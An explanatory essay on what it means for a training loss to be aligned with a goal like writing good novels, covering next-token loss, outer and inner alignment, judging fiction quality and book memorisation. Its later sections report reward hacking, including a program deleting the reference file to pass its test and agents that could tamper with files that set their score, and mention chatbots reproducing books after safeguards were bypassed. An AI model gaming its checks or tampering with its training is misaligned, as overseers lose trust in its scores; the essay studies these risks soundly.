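# Whether a loss function can be aligned with a goal such as writing good text

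## What a loss function is and what it could mean for one to match a goal

A loss function scores a machine-learning model's output on a training example with a single number, and training adjusts the model to lower that number. For the language models behind chatbots, the first stage of training uses a loss that measures how poorly the model predicts text somebody has already written. People want other things from these models, such as correct answers, clear summaries or novels worth reading. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, therefore ask whether a loss function is "aligned" with a particular goal.

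In a 2022 post, *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, questioned the phrase "loss function aligned with a goal". He asked what a listener should expect to observe if somebody announced a loss function perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. Answering this requires knowing something about what a loss does during training.

### How training uses the loss

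Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

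The training text supplies the correct answer at every position, namely the token that the writer used. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Take the sentence "It was raining hard", treat each word as one token, and suppose the model produces these probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability given to it | Loss in nats |
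|---|---|---|---|
| It | was | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| It was | raining | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| It was raining | hard | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The mean is 1.46 nats, a nat being the unit that comes with natural logarithms. For a text of $T$ predicted tokens the general formula is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. This is the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy.

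Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss, instead. Here it is $e^{1.46}$, or about 4.3. The appendix to *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) explains perplexity as an effective number of choices. In its example, a loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were picking uniformly among roughly seven tokens at each step. The model in the table did about as well on its three tokens as a uniform guess among four or five options.

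The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that appears in the text. If the model gave "raining" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 whether the other 0.9 went to "pouring" or to "marmalade". Because the formula takes a logarithm, the change in loss depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1.

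Gradient descent uses the loss to change the model. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes the procedure for a model trained on a textbook about the CANDU reactor. The training code runs the model on a small batch of passages to get a probability distribution at every position, then computes the loss against the tokens in the book. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The code moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the cycle with another batch. In the example above, one step might raise the probability of "raining" from 0.10 to 0.12, which would lower the loss for that token from 2.30 to 2.12 and the mean loss to 1.40.

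This loss comes from maximum likelihood, an older statistical method. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the method with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. A fair coin would do that with probability 0.001. A coin with a 0.85 chance of heads would do it with probability 0.24, the highest probability for any coin, so the method selects 0.85. Next-token training applies the same idea to text. The three probabilities in the table multiply to 0.0125, which is the probability the model gave to the rest of the sentence after "It". The negative logarithm of 0.0125 is 4.38, the sum of the three losses. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as making the training text more probable under the model. Hanada says that nobody can prove likelihood is the right criterion and that people use it because it seems natural.

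A model could also reach low loss on the training text by memorising it. Hanada notes that practitioners therefore measure performance on a separate test set, which they don't use to adjust the weights.

### From trained weights to written text

So far the model has only assigned probabilities to other people's sentences. To make it write, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. The rule for picking the token is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would continue "So long and thanks for" with "all" every time, while plain sampling would choose "all" 44% of the time. Lecture slides from Vassar (2025) place both methods on a scale called temperature, with greedy decoding at 0 and plain sampling at 1. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities towards pure randomness. At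 a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities in the textbook's example become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. Changing the temperature can change the text a great deal without changing the weights or the loss.

A model trained only to predict text is a base model. Base models are awkward to use, and *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes their behaviour as erratic. Developers therefore train them further, in a stage called post-training. This stage usually includes fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In instruction tuning, for example, the dataset pairs instructions with suitable responses. Another part of post-training rewards the model for whole outputs instead of training it to imitate examples. Prompting comes after training and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, does not change the model's weights. It changes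 only the text on which the model conditions its predictions.

"The loss" of a finished chatbot is ambiguous because training has several stages, so anyone who claims that the loss matches the goal has to say which stage they mean. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a model trained on a large body of general text. They fine-tuned it to predict the summaries in a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts, each summarised by the person who had posted it. They then trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two summaries a human judge would prefer, and trained the summariser to produce summaries that scored highly on the reward model. Training on the general text and on the Reddit summaries used the same kind of next-token loss, but the last stage had a different objective.

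### How "aligned" came to describe a loss

The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper discusses the possibility that a trained network itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective of its own. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The base optimizer is the training procedure, typically gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion by which that procedure selects among possible models. In ordinary training, the base objective is the loss.

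Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. For machine learning, the paper defines it as "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the toy example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze where every door happens to be red. An agent that learned to seek red things would earn full reward in training, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects it would seek those objects instead, which is an inner failure. The example would show an outer failure if the designers wanted the agent to leave the building and some of the doors opened onto cupboards. The reward for reaching a door would then be the wrong reward, however faithfully the agent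 learned it.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that once training has finished, the model's output no longer depends directly on the base objective, which here is the loss. The loss shaped the weights during training, but afterwards only the weights, the input and the decoding method determine what the model writes.

Researchers working on text soon used similar language. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 of a "misalignment" between maximising the likelihood of human-written text and producing outputs that people judge to be good, and they gave three causes. Likelihood does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice among synonyms. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every human example, including the poor ones. Finally, when the model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier tokens, so it can end up with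 contexts unlike its training text and perform worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, called the next-token objective itself misaligned, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes a mismatch in units, with the loss applied to single tokens and almost every evaluation of a language model applied to the whole output.

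These reasons to expect trouble compare a description of the loss with a description of the goal, but they leave open what would make a loss aligned. Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on the 2019 paper, tried to define this in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). He calls an objective function outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. In that limit, according to a footnote, a model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. The limit is meant to exclude a lookup table that reaches the optimum on a finite set of data by storing the answers. Because the definition covers all optimal models, a single badly behaved one is enough for the objective to fail the definition.

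In these definitions, "intent aligned" has a technical meaning that depends on a second term, "impact aligned". Hubinger calls an agent impact aligned if it takes no actions that humans would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. An agent is intent aligned if a second agent, pursuing without mistakes the objective that the first one's behaviour appears to pursue, would be impact aligned. This is easy to confuse with doing what the designers asked for. The definition doesn't cover literary merit, so a loss could meet it even if every perfect minimiser wrote dull, harmless novels. Somebody who calls a loss aligned with writing good novels must therefore either be using the looser 2019 sense, a match with an intended goal, or be adapting the 2020 definition by replacing "intent aligned" with "writes good novels". Hubinger himself went on using the looser sense. In an early 2021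 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he described outer alignment as the problem of aligning the loss function with human goals, meaning what one is trying to get the system to do.

The 2020 definition still needs clarifying. A reviewer commented that several of the terms were confusing and asked for mathematical notation and at least one simple worked model. The post *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* applies a closely related definition to pure prediction, and its conclusion depends on what "optimal performance" means. It considers a predictor that is uncertain whether it is running inside a simulation, and accepts existing arguments that this uncertainty could corrupt its predictions. Almost no objective is outer aligned if "optimal performance" allows for that uncertainty, but prediction can be if the predictor is required to know its actual situation, even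 though the training code is the same in both cases.

### Four usages of "loss"

Turner quotes the 2019 definition as a sentence he has trouble understanding. He suspects that "loss" is used for several ideas at once, and he distinguishes four of them.

Physical loss is the numbers that training code computes on hardware during a run. Turner's example is the result of calling the cross-entropy function in PyTorch, a common programming library. If a bug made that code return zero for every passage, the physical loss would be zero, even if the mathematical formula gave a different value.

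Mathematical loss is an abstract function attached to an idealised learning problem that people can prove theorems about. Turner illustrates it for images with the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, treated as a set of ideal images with true labels, and cross-entropy as a mathematical function. For text, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats a corpus as a sample from an unknown probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the data distribution, and defines the expected loss when a model predicts the next token from a context of length $n$. The lowest possible value of that expected loss is the conditional entropy, the average surprise that would remain for a predictor that knew the data distribution exactly. Nobody has calculated this expected loss for English, because nobody has the distribution, so a training run estimates it from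 samples.

In a third usage, people say that a loss "represents" a goal, such as writing good novels, or that it encodes the goal or is aligned with it. Turner proposed dropping this usage, but some of the researchers who replied to him resisted.

The fourth is the loss as something an agent cares about. Turner thinks this can be acceptable shorthand if the speaker says which kind of caring they mean. An agent might want a low number in the memory register that holds the loss, or it might want its predictions to match what later happens, with cross-entropy measuring how bad each miss is. These two agents could behave very differently, since overwriting the register would satisfy only the first. Training an agent with a loss does not imply that it has either motive, because computing a loss to update a network is a different process from the network wanting something.

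### Three readings of "aligned with writing good novels"

Turner offers three things that the claim about novels might lead a listener to expect:

1. The physical reading: a model can reach low physical loss only if it has in fact written a good novel.
2. The idealised reading: in some mathematical idealisation of the learning problem, the loss is at its minimum only when the model outputs text of the kind found in novels we rightly consider good. Turner immediately adds the question of which idealisation.
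3. The prompting reading: training a model on this loss, with a particular learning setup, in fact yields a language model that people can easily prompt to write high-quality novels.

Hubinger's 2020 definition has the same form as the idealised reading, because both are about what is true at the optimum. The prompting reading is about one actual training run, which stops well before any optimum, and it covers the data, the starting weights and the optimiser as well as the loss.

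A single loss can match a goal under some of these readings and not others. Suppose a model writes an entire novel at every training step. A jury whose verdict nobody disputes reads it, and the code records a loss of 0 if the novel is good and 1 otherwise. The physical reading holds because only a good novel can receive a 0. The idealised reading also holds if the idealisation allows a search through every possible model, since some of them write only good novels. But the prompting reading fails when training starts from random weights, because the network writes strings of unrelated tokens and every string receives a 1. Equal scores give gradient descent no direction in which to move the weights, so after a million novels the network still produces gibberish.

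Now suppose the jury and the scoring stay the same, but the base model writes a good novel once in fifty attempts. The scores now differ between attempts, so training can reinforce the better ones, and the prompting reading may well be true. The two cases have the same loss function and differ only in the model that training starts from.

A next-token loss can show the opposite pattern. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to predict the text of a large library of good novels, and anyone can then get a good new novel from it with a one-line prompt. The prompting reading is true by assumption, but the physical reading is false because the model wrote no novel during training. The training code computed the low losses by comparing the model's probabilities with tokens that novelists had already written.

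Under the idealised reading, we can't say whether this loss is aligned with a goal until we specify the data distribution. The formula is the same whether the text comes from that library or from the whole web, but a model that predicts the library perfectly would write different things from one that predicts the web perfectly. Two people could agree on the training code and all its output but disagree about whether the loss is aligned with writing good novels, because one has the library in mind and the other the web.

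## Fixing what counts as good text and who judges it

All three readings of "aligned with writing good novels" use the words "good novel", so nobody can check them without first saying which texts count as good. Unlike the imaginary jury whose verdict nobody disputes, real judges disagree, and their verdicts depend on who they are, how much of the text they read, what they compare it with and when they decide. Anyone who claims that a loss matches the goal should settle these choices before looking at the model's output, because otherwise they can pick whichever definition of "good" the output happens to meet.

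### Whose judgement counts

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 317 million real-world judgements on 2.8 million texts and sorts the judgements into three kinds. For fiction, gatekeepers decide which manuscripts get book deals, experts choose stories for magazines and awards, and ordinary readers vote for stories posted online. Any of these groups' judgements could define "good", and a model might satisfy one group but not another.

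In a study by Porter and Machery (2024), general readers rated AI poems higher than poems by famous poets. According to a press release from Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Five of the ten poems were by famous poets, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the style of famous poets. Porter and Machery used the first poems the model produced rather than selecting the best. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the overall quality of the AI poems about one point higher, and every AI poem scored above every human one. If authorship had no bearing on the ratings, the five AI poems would take the top five places only once in 252 times.

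The participants were not experts. In the study's other experiment, 90% of participants said they read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that such readers prefer poems that are easy to understand. Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, replied with a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Both sides could be right, because casual readers can enjoy a poem that a critic finds banal.

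The poetry study also shows why judges shouldn't know who wrote each text. Readers rated a poem's overall quality about 0.8 points lower when they were told it came from an AI, whether or not that was true.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to trace such conflicts to what readers value. They pooled five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in sentiment. They trained a model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher. The readers fell into two groups. Readability and rich vocabulary best predicted the choices of one group, mostly non-experts. The other group, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story.

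Marco and colleagues also list earlier studies in which average readers favoured AI text and literary experts favoured human text. These studies don't isolate the effect of expertise, because the experts always compared AI with professional writers, while one of the two groups of average readers compared it with average writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) avoided this problem by showing the same pairs of passages to 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers. When the AI passages came from prompted models, changing the judges reversed the result. A majority of the trained writers preferred the human passage in 83% of pairs, while a majority of the lay readers did so in 44%.

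### How well judges agree

Choosing a group of judges helps only if its members agree reasonably often. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, two judges answering at random would agree half the time, so a kappa of 0.41 means the actual judges agree about 70% of the time.

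Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, asked eight creative-writing experts how they would measure creativity in short fiction, and turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no questions called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. The questions include whether the story works on more than one level of meaning and whether its characters are suitably complex. Ten other experts, including professors and literary agents, then applied the test to 48 stories, three experts to a story, without knowing who had written them. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of those twelve plots.

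Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, averaged 0.41 across the 14 questions. It was highest, at 0.66, for originality of theme and levels of meaning, and lowest, at 0.27, for coherence and the balance between scene and summary. Perhaps surprisingly, the experts agreed more on whether a story has subtext than on whether it is coherent.

The experts agreed better on how many of the 14 tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between them. Averaging several experts makes the score more reliable still. If the correlation between single judges is $r$, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ judges is

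$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

so panels of three would correlate at about 0.87. That is probably optimistic for a contest between good writers. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests and the GPT-3.5 stories 9%, and experts can more easily agree on the order of stories that differ so much.

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, agreement on writing quality (kappa) was between 0.41 and 0.67 among trained writers and between 0.07 and 0.22 among lay readers. If both answers were equally common, two trained writers would agree on roughly 70% to 84% of pairs and two lay readers on 54% to 61%. Experts' agreement also varies with the material. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), which tested a method for evaluating very short Spanish fiction, reports that literary experts agreed most about the two pieces by an expert human author.

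Agreement about whole books is much lower. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings. Differences between books explained 3.5% of the variation in ratings, while differences between readers explained 30%. Among people who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, the share due to books rose to 7.7%. If these shares are used as $r$ in the formula above, a book's average rating would need about 110 readers from the full sample, or nearly 50 from the more active group, to reach a reliability of 0.8.

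Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that literary quality depends on the reader to an extreme degree. Their data support this for books on Goodreads, but publishers have already rejected most incompetent manuscripts, and readers choose what to read. Differences between books would probably explain much more of the variation in readers' judgments if the sample included incompetent novels, such as ones whose characters' names change by mistake halfway through.

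### What judges read and what they compare it with

Chakrabarty and Dhillon used passages of 200 to 450 words, arguing that these isolate the voice and style a writer must sustain in a longer work. They acknowledge that such passages may not show plot, character development or structure. A model could therefore win every comparison of passages and still be unable to finish a novel. Several Torrance questions, such as the one about the ending, make sense only for a complete story.

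The human and model texts also need to be comparable. In "Art or Artifice?", the *New Yorker* writers had written whatever they wanted, whereas the models worked from a summary of someone else's plot. Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave the human writers and the models the same description of a scene and asked both to write it in the style of a well-known author. This made the task equal, but the human writers weren't using their own voices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon didn't compare the models' writing with the well-known author's original passage, because judges might have recognised it or found it online.

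Judges can also score each text against a fixed list of criteria, or rubric, without comparing it to another text. The Torrance test works this way, and even the *New Yorker* stories didn't pass every question. A rubric can miss things that readers care about. Spangher, Huang and colleagues tested how well two kinds of model predicted human preferences. One used only programs and written criteria, while the other also learned from the texts themselves. In creative writing, humour and peer review, written criteria captured only 61% to 85% of the predictable preference. The researchers do not claim that the rest is knowledge people can't put into words, though they tried to rule out several other explanations.

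*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model could convey a concept to another. Some concepts, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to remain hard to convey even with larger models. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. Judges may therefore agree that one passage has the better voice even if nobody can write a rule for it, which is a reason to prefer having them compare passages directly over using a rubric.

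### When the judgement is made

In the comments on Turner's post, one reader argued that training a model to write great novels would require ratings from people who had reflected on each novel for years after reading it. A novel that changes a culture often doesn't show its effect until long after publication. The commenter added that a culture partly makes a novel great by associating an insight with it. If this is right, no score available during training can measure whether a novel is great, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

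Another commenter replied that the score would then take a very long time to compute. That makes the loss impractical but not impossible in principle. A developer could also train a model on old novels with settled reputations and use it to score new ones. But this would only predict a new novel's reputation, and the prediction could be wrong for reasons unrelated to the text, since the same book might have become popular in one decade and gone unnoticed in another. Waiting doesn't guarantee a final answer either, because later readers sometimes lose interest in books that earlier readers celebrated.

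The argument is therefore strong for great writing but much weaker for competent writing. By the end of a book, a reader can tell whether the plot contradicts itself, whether the dialogue is wooden and whether they wanted to keep reading. Experts may still disagree about these things, as they did about coherence in the Torrance test, but more judges will help with that and waiting ten years probably won't. Nobody can confirm during the training run that a loss is aligned with writing great novels, but the claim that it is aligned with writing competent ones can be tested as soon as people have read them.

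### How many comparisons are needed

Suppose judges choose between a model's text and a human's, and the model's true rate of winning is 55%. To distinguish this from an even split, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent comparisons needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

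The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. Detecting a larger preference takes far fewer comparisons, about 194 for a true rate of 60% and 47 for 70%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had 150 pairs for prompted models and 90 for a model trained further on the authors' books. If the pairs were independent, 150 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of about 61%, and 90 would give the same chance for about 65%, so they could easily have missed a 55% preference.

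Comparisons made by the same reader aren't independent. If each reader makes $m$ comparisons and $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same reader, the required number of comparisons is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 comparisons per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 2,260 comparisons from 113 readers. Researchers should estimate $\rho$ from their own data rather than use the 30% figure from Goodreads. Some of that figure reflects readers who give everybody five stars, which doesn't affect their choice between two texts, though a taste for plain or ornate prose does.

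Repeated texts cause a similar problem. If 780 people choose between the same two stories, the result shows which one people prefer but gives little evidence about the model's other stories. Different texts can also be related. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 150 pairs covered 50 authors, with three pairs for each author's scene.

Cost and reading time then limit what anyone can check. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for judging ten pairs of passages, so having three experts judge each of 780 pairs would cost about $17,600. For novels of 90,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 12 hours to read one pair, and 780 pairs would take about 9,400 hours even with one reader per pair.

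### Three targets

These choices make it possible to state targets precisely enough to check. The three targets below are in order of difficulty, and each is judged on the model's first output, with no human editing or selection.

1. **The passage target.** The model and a trained writer each write 200 to 450 words from the same description of a scene. Three trained writers who don't know the source of either passage choose the better one. The model meets the target if it wins significantly more than half of the pairs, in a study large enough to detect a true rate of 55%.
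2. **The story target.** The model writes complete stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words from one-sentence plots. Three experts apply the 14 Torrance questions to these and to recently published magazine stories, again without knowing the sources. The model meets the target if its stories pass, on average, within one test of the number that the published stories pass. For the *New Yorker* stories, that number was 11.9.
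3. **The novel target.** The model writes complete novels from short prompts. Regular readers of the genre read each one to the end, along with a recent novel from an established publisher, without knowing which is which. The model meets the target if readers choose its novels at least as often as the published ones, both on finishing and when asked again a year later.

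## Checking whether low loss in the training run requires good text

The physical reading is that a model can reach low physical loss only if it has written a good novel. This is the easiest of Turner's three readings to check, because it is about code that anyone on the project can read and numbers the run has already recorded.

### What the training code scores

As the example of the library of good novels showed, the physical reading, taken literally, is false for next-token loss, because the model writes nothing during training. It predicts each word from the writer's earlier words rather than from words it has picked itself, which is called teacher forcing.

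Low loss on a good novel doesn't mean that the model is likely to write that novel. A book of 90,000 words is about 118,000 tokens. If the model's mean loss on it is 2 nats per token, the probability of producing exactly that book by plain sampling is $e^{-236{,}000}$, or about 1 in $10^{102{,}000}$. A model that can write many different novels has to spread its probability over all of them, so this isn't a defect. But we can learn little from the loss on one book about what the model would write instead.

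A supporter of the physical reading could make the weaker claim that low loss requires the *ability* to write good text, whether or not the model has used it. This claim is worth testing properly, because a model that predicts novels well has presumably learned something about how novels go. It is false if a model can reach low loss without that ability.

### Memorised books

A model that has memorized a book can predict it almost perfectly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The test used 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training.

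For each book they took a window of 100 tokens, moved it forward by ten characters, and repeated this to the end, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The first 50 tokens of each window served as context. Multiplying together the probabilities that the model gave to the next 50 tokens gives $p$, the chance that the model would reproduce them exactly. The calculation uses teacher forcing, as training does, so the model again writes nothing. If $\bar L$ is the mean loss on those 50 tokens, then

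$$p = e^{-50\bar L}$$

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. This may sound lax, but it requires a mean loss of at most $\ln(1000)/50$, about 0.14 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 87% for every token. (They considered only the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescaled the probabilities, so the ordinary loss would be slightly higher.)

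Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were extreme exceptions. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Chance of exact reproduction | Highest mean loss (nats) | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
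|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.092 | 90.89% | 25.48% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 0.046 | 75.44% | 15.00% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.014 | 43.26% | 4.40% | 0.08% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. But it had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Books3.

Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 70B the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D" and generated text with beam search, a decoding method that follows several candidate continuations at once and ends with the most probable. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. Otherwise they fed it only its own output. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match.

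The model wrote this out from a very short prompt, and a jury that had never heard of Harry Potter would probably call it a good children's novel. But that isn't evidence that the model could write another one. The novel-writing target set out earlier must therefore also require that the text doesn't reproduce existing books.

The measured amount of memorisation also depends on whether one scores the model or lets it write. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports both measurements for an earlier Meta model, Llama 2 70B, on *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding reproduced 7.24% of the tested passages word for word, while calculating the probability of the true continuation identified 20.91% as extractable. Greedy decoding found fewer passages with the same weights because it follows only one path through the probabilities.

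Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 and recovered large parts of some books, sometimes after bypassing the developer's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book nearly verbatim, though most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book.

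Memorisation can explain very low loss on a famous book, but it explains little of a low average loss across many books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages in Books3. If the loss on those passages is 0.1 nats a token instead of, say, 2, the average over the whole collection falls by 0.006 × 1.9, or about 0.01 nats. Looser memorisation that misses the threshold could lower the average further. Even so, a model with a low average loss across many books has probably learned a good deal that applies to text it hasn't memorised, which gives some support to the weaker version of the claim.

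### Boilerplate and repetition

To make sure they weren't counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues also ran their method on books that the models couldn't have seen. One was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting Llama 3.1's training data. Apart from popular quotations, the only text that passed the threshold was the copyright notice. No other passage had a $p$ as high as $10^{-15}$, so the model's average loss was more than 0.69 nats per token on even the most predictable 50 tokens of the story. On the copyright notice, it was at most 0.14.

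A second check used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. On Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 passed the threshold in only four places. All four were well-known quotations, including some from the King James Bible and one from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The King James Bible and a publisher's copyright notice have very little in common as writing, but the internet holds many copies of both.

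Repetition within a text also lowers the loss. Suppose a file contains the sentence "It was raining hard" a thousand times. The loss on the first copy totals 4.38 nats, as in the earlier example. If the model then gives every later token a probability of 0.99, because the pattern is already in its context, the mean loss per token for the file is about 0.011 nats, far lower than it would be for any novel worth reading.

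A developer can therefore lower the recorded loss just by changing the data. If a model's loss averages 2 nats per token on prose and 0.1 on boilerplate, its mean loss is 1.81 nats on a dataset that is one-tenth boilerplate and 1.05 on one that is half boilerplate. A lower loss is evidence of a better predictor only if both losses come from the same text, tokenized the same way.

### Code that computes the wrong number

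So far the code has at least computed the intended formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a run in which it did not. They were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue excerpts from books in a chosen style, such as a positive tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Training was then supposed to raise

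$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for continuation $y$ of excerpt $x$. The model in training gives that continuation a probability of $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the original model gives it $\rho(y\mid x)$. The second term, whose strength depends on $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting away from the original. Without this penalty, a model can reach high scores with text that makes no sense.

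While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the penalty for drifting turns into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so for that term the two errors cancelled out. The quantity that training actually raised was, in effect,

$$-r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

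The model therefore learned to write natural-looking text that scored as badly as possible. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism, like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, that would let any labeller stop a run that was going wrong.

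The run successfully raised the quantity that the code was actually optimizing. Nobody could have found the fault by studying the formula for $R$, because the formula was correct. The mathematical loss and the physical loss differed, and only the physical loss changed the weights.

A comparable bug could ruin next-token training. Suppose the code compares each prediction with the token at the current position instead of the next one. The model already has that token in its input, so it can learn to copy it and reduce the loss almost to zero. When asked to continue a sentence, the model then repeats the last word forever. A separate test set wouldn't expose the problem if the same faulty code computed the test loss.

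### When the output can change its own score

A scoring rule can also fail because the thing it scores interferes with it. In a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, Joel Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repaired faulty software by evolving new versions of it. One version got a perfect score by deleting the reference file that held the correct output. The test then had nothing to compare the program's output with and reported no errors.

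Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Turner. He thought that the physical implementation of a loss matters most when the loss depends on what happens after the model acts. If the model learns by imitation, he argued, the implementation has no special significance, because gradient descent won't select models that act in the world to alter that implementation. He said the same of feedback on a model's process rather than its results. But he allowed that a model might act in the world to change its own training.

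The training loop for next-token prediction supports his claim. The text exists before the model processes it, and the code uses the model's probabilities only to compare them with that text. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities get the same loss, so training cannot favour a model that would tamper with the file. An agent that writes and runs programs is in the same situation as GenProg. Its output can reach files on the computer, perhaps including the ones that determine its score, and training will reinforce tampering if it raises that score.

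Christiano's argument is about tampering, though, so the physical loss still can't be safely ignored in imitation learning. If a bug compares predictions with the wrong token, training produces a worthless model even though the model didn't tamper with anything. A reviewer of a next-token run can reasonably set aside the worry that the model interfered with its score, but still has to confirm that the code is correct.

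### Whether bad text gets a high loss

In the same reply, Christiano defended a different use of the loss. He finds it helpful to ask whether a model that behaves badly will receive a high loss. If so, gradient descent should correct the behaviour given enough time. The remaining worries are that the optimiser gets stuck or that the model does serious damage before it is corrected. He added that selecting a model for low loss across a broad range of training situations gives some reason to expect low loss in others.

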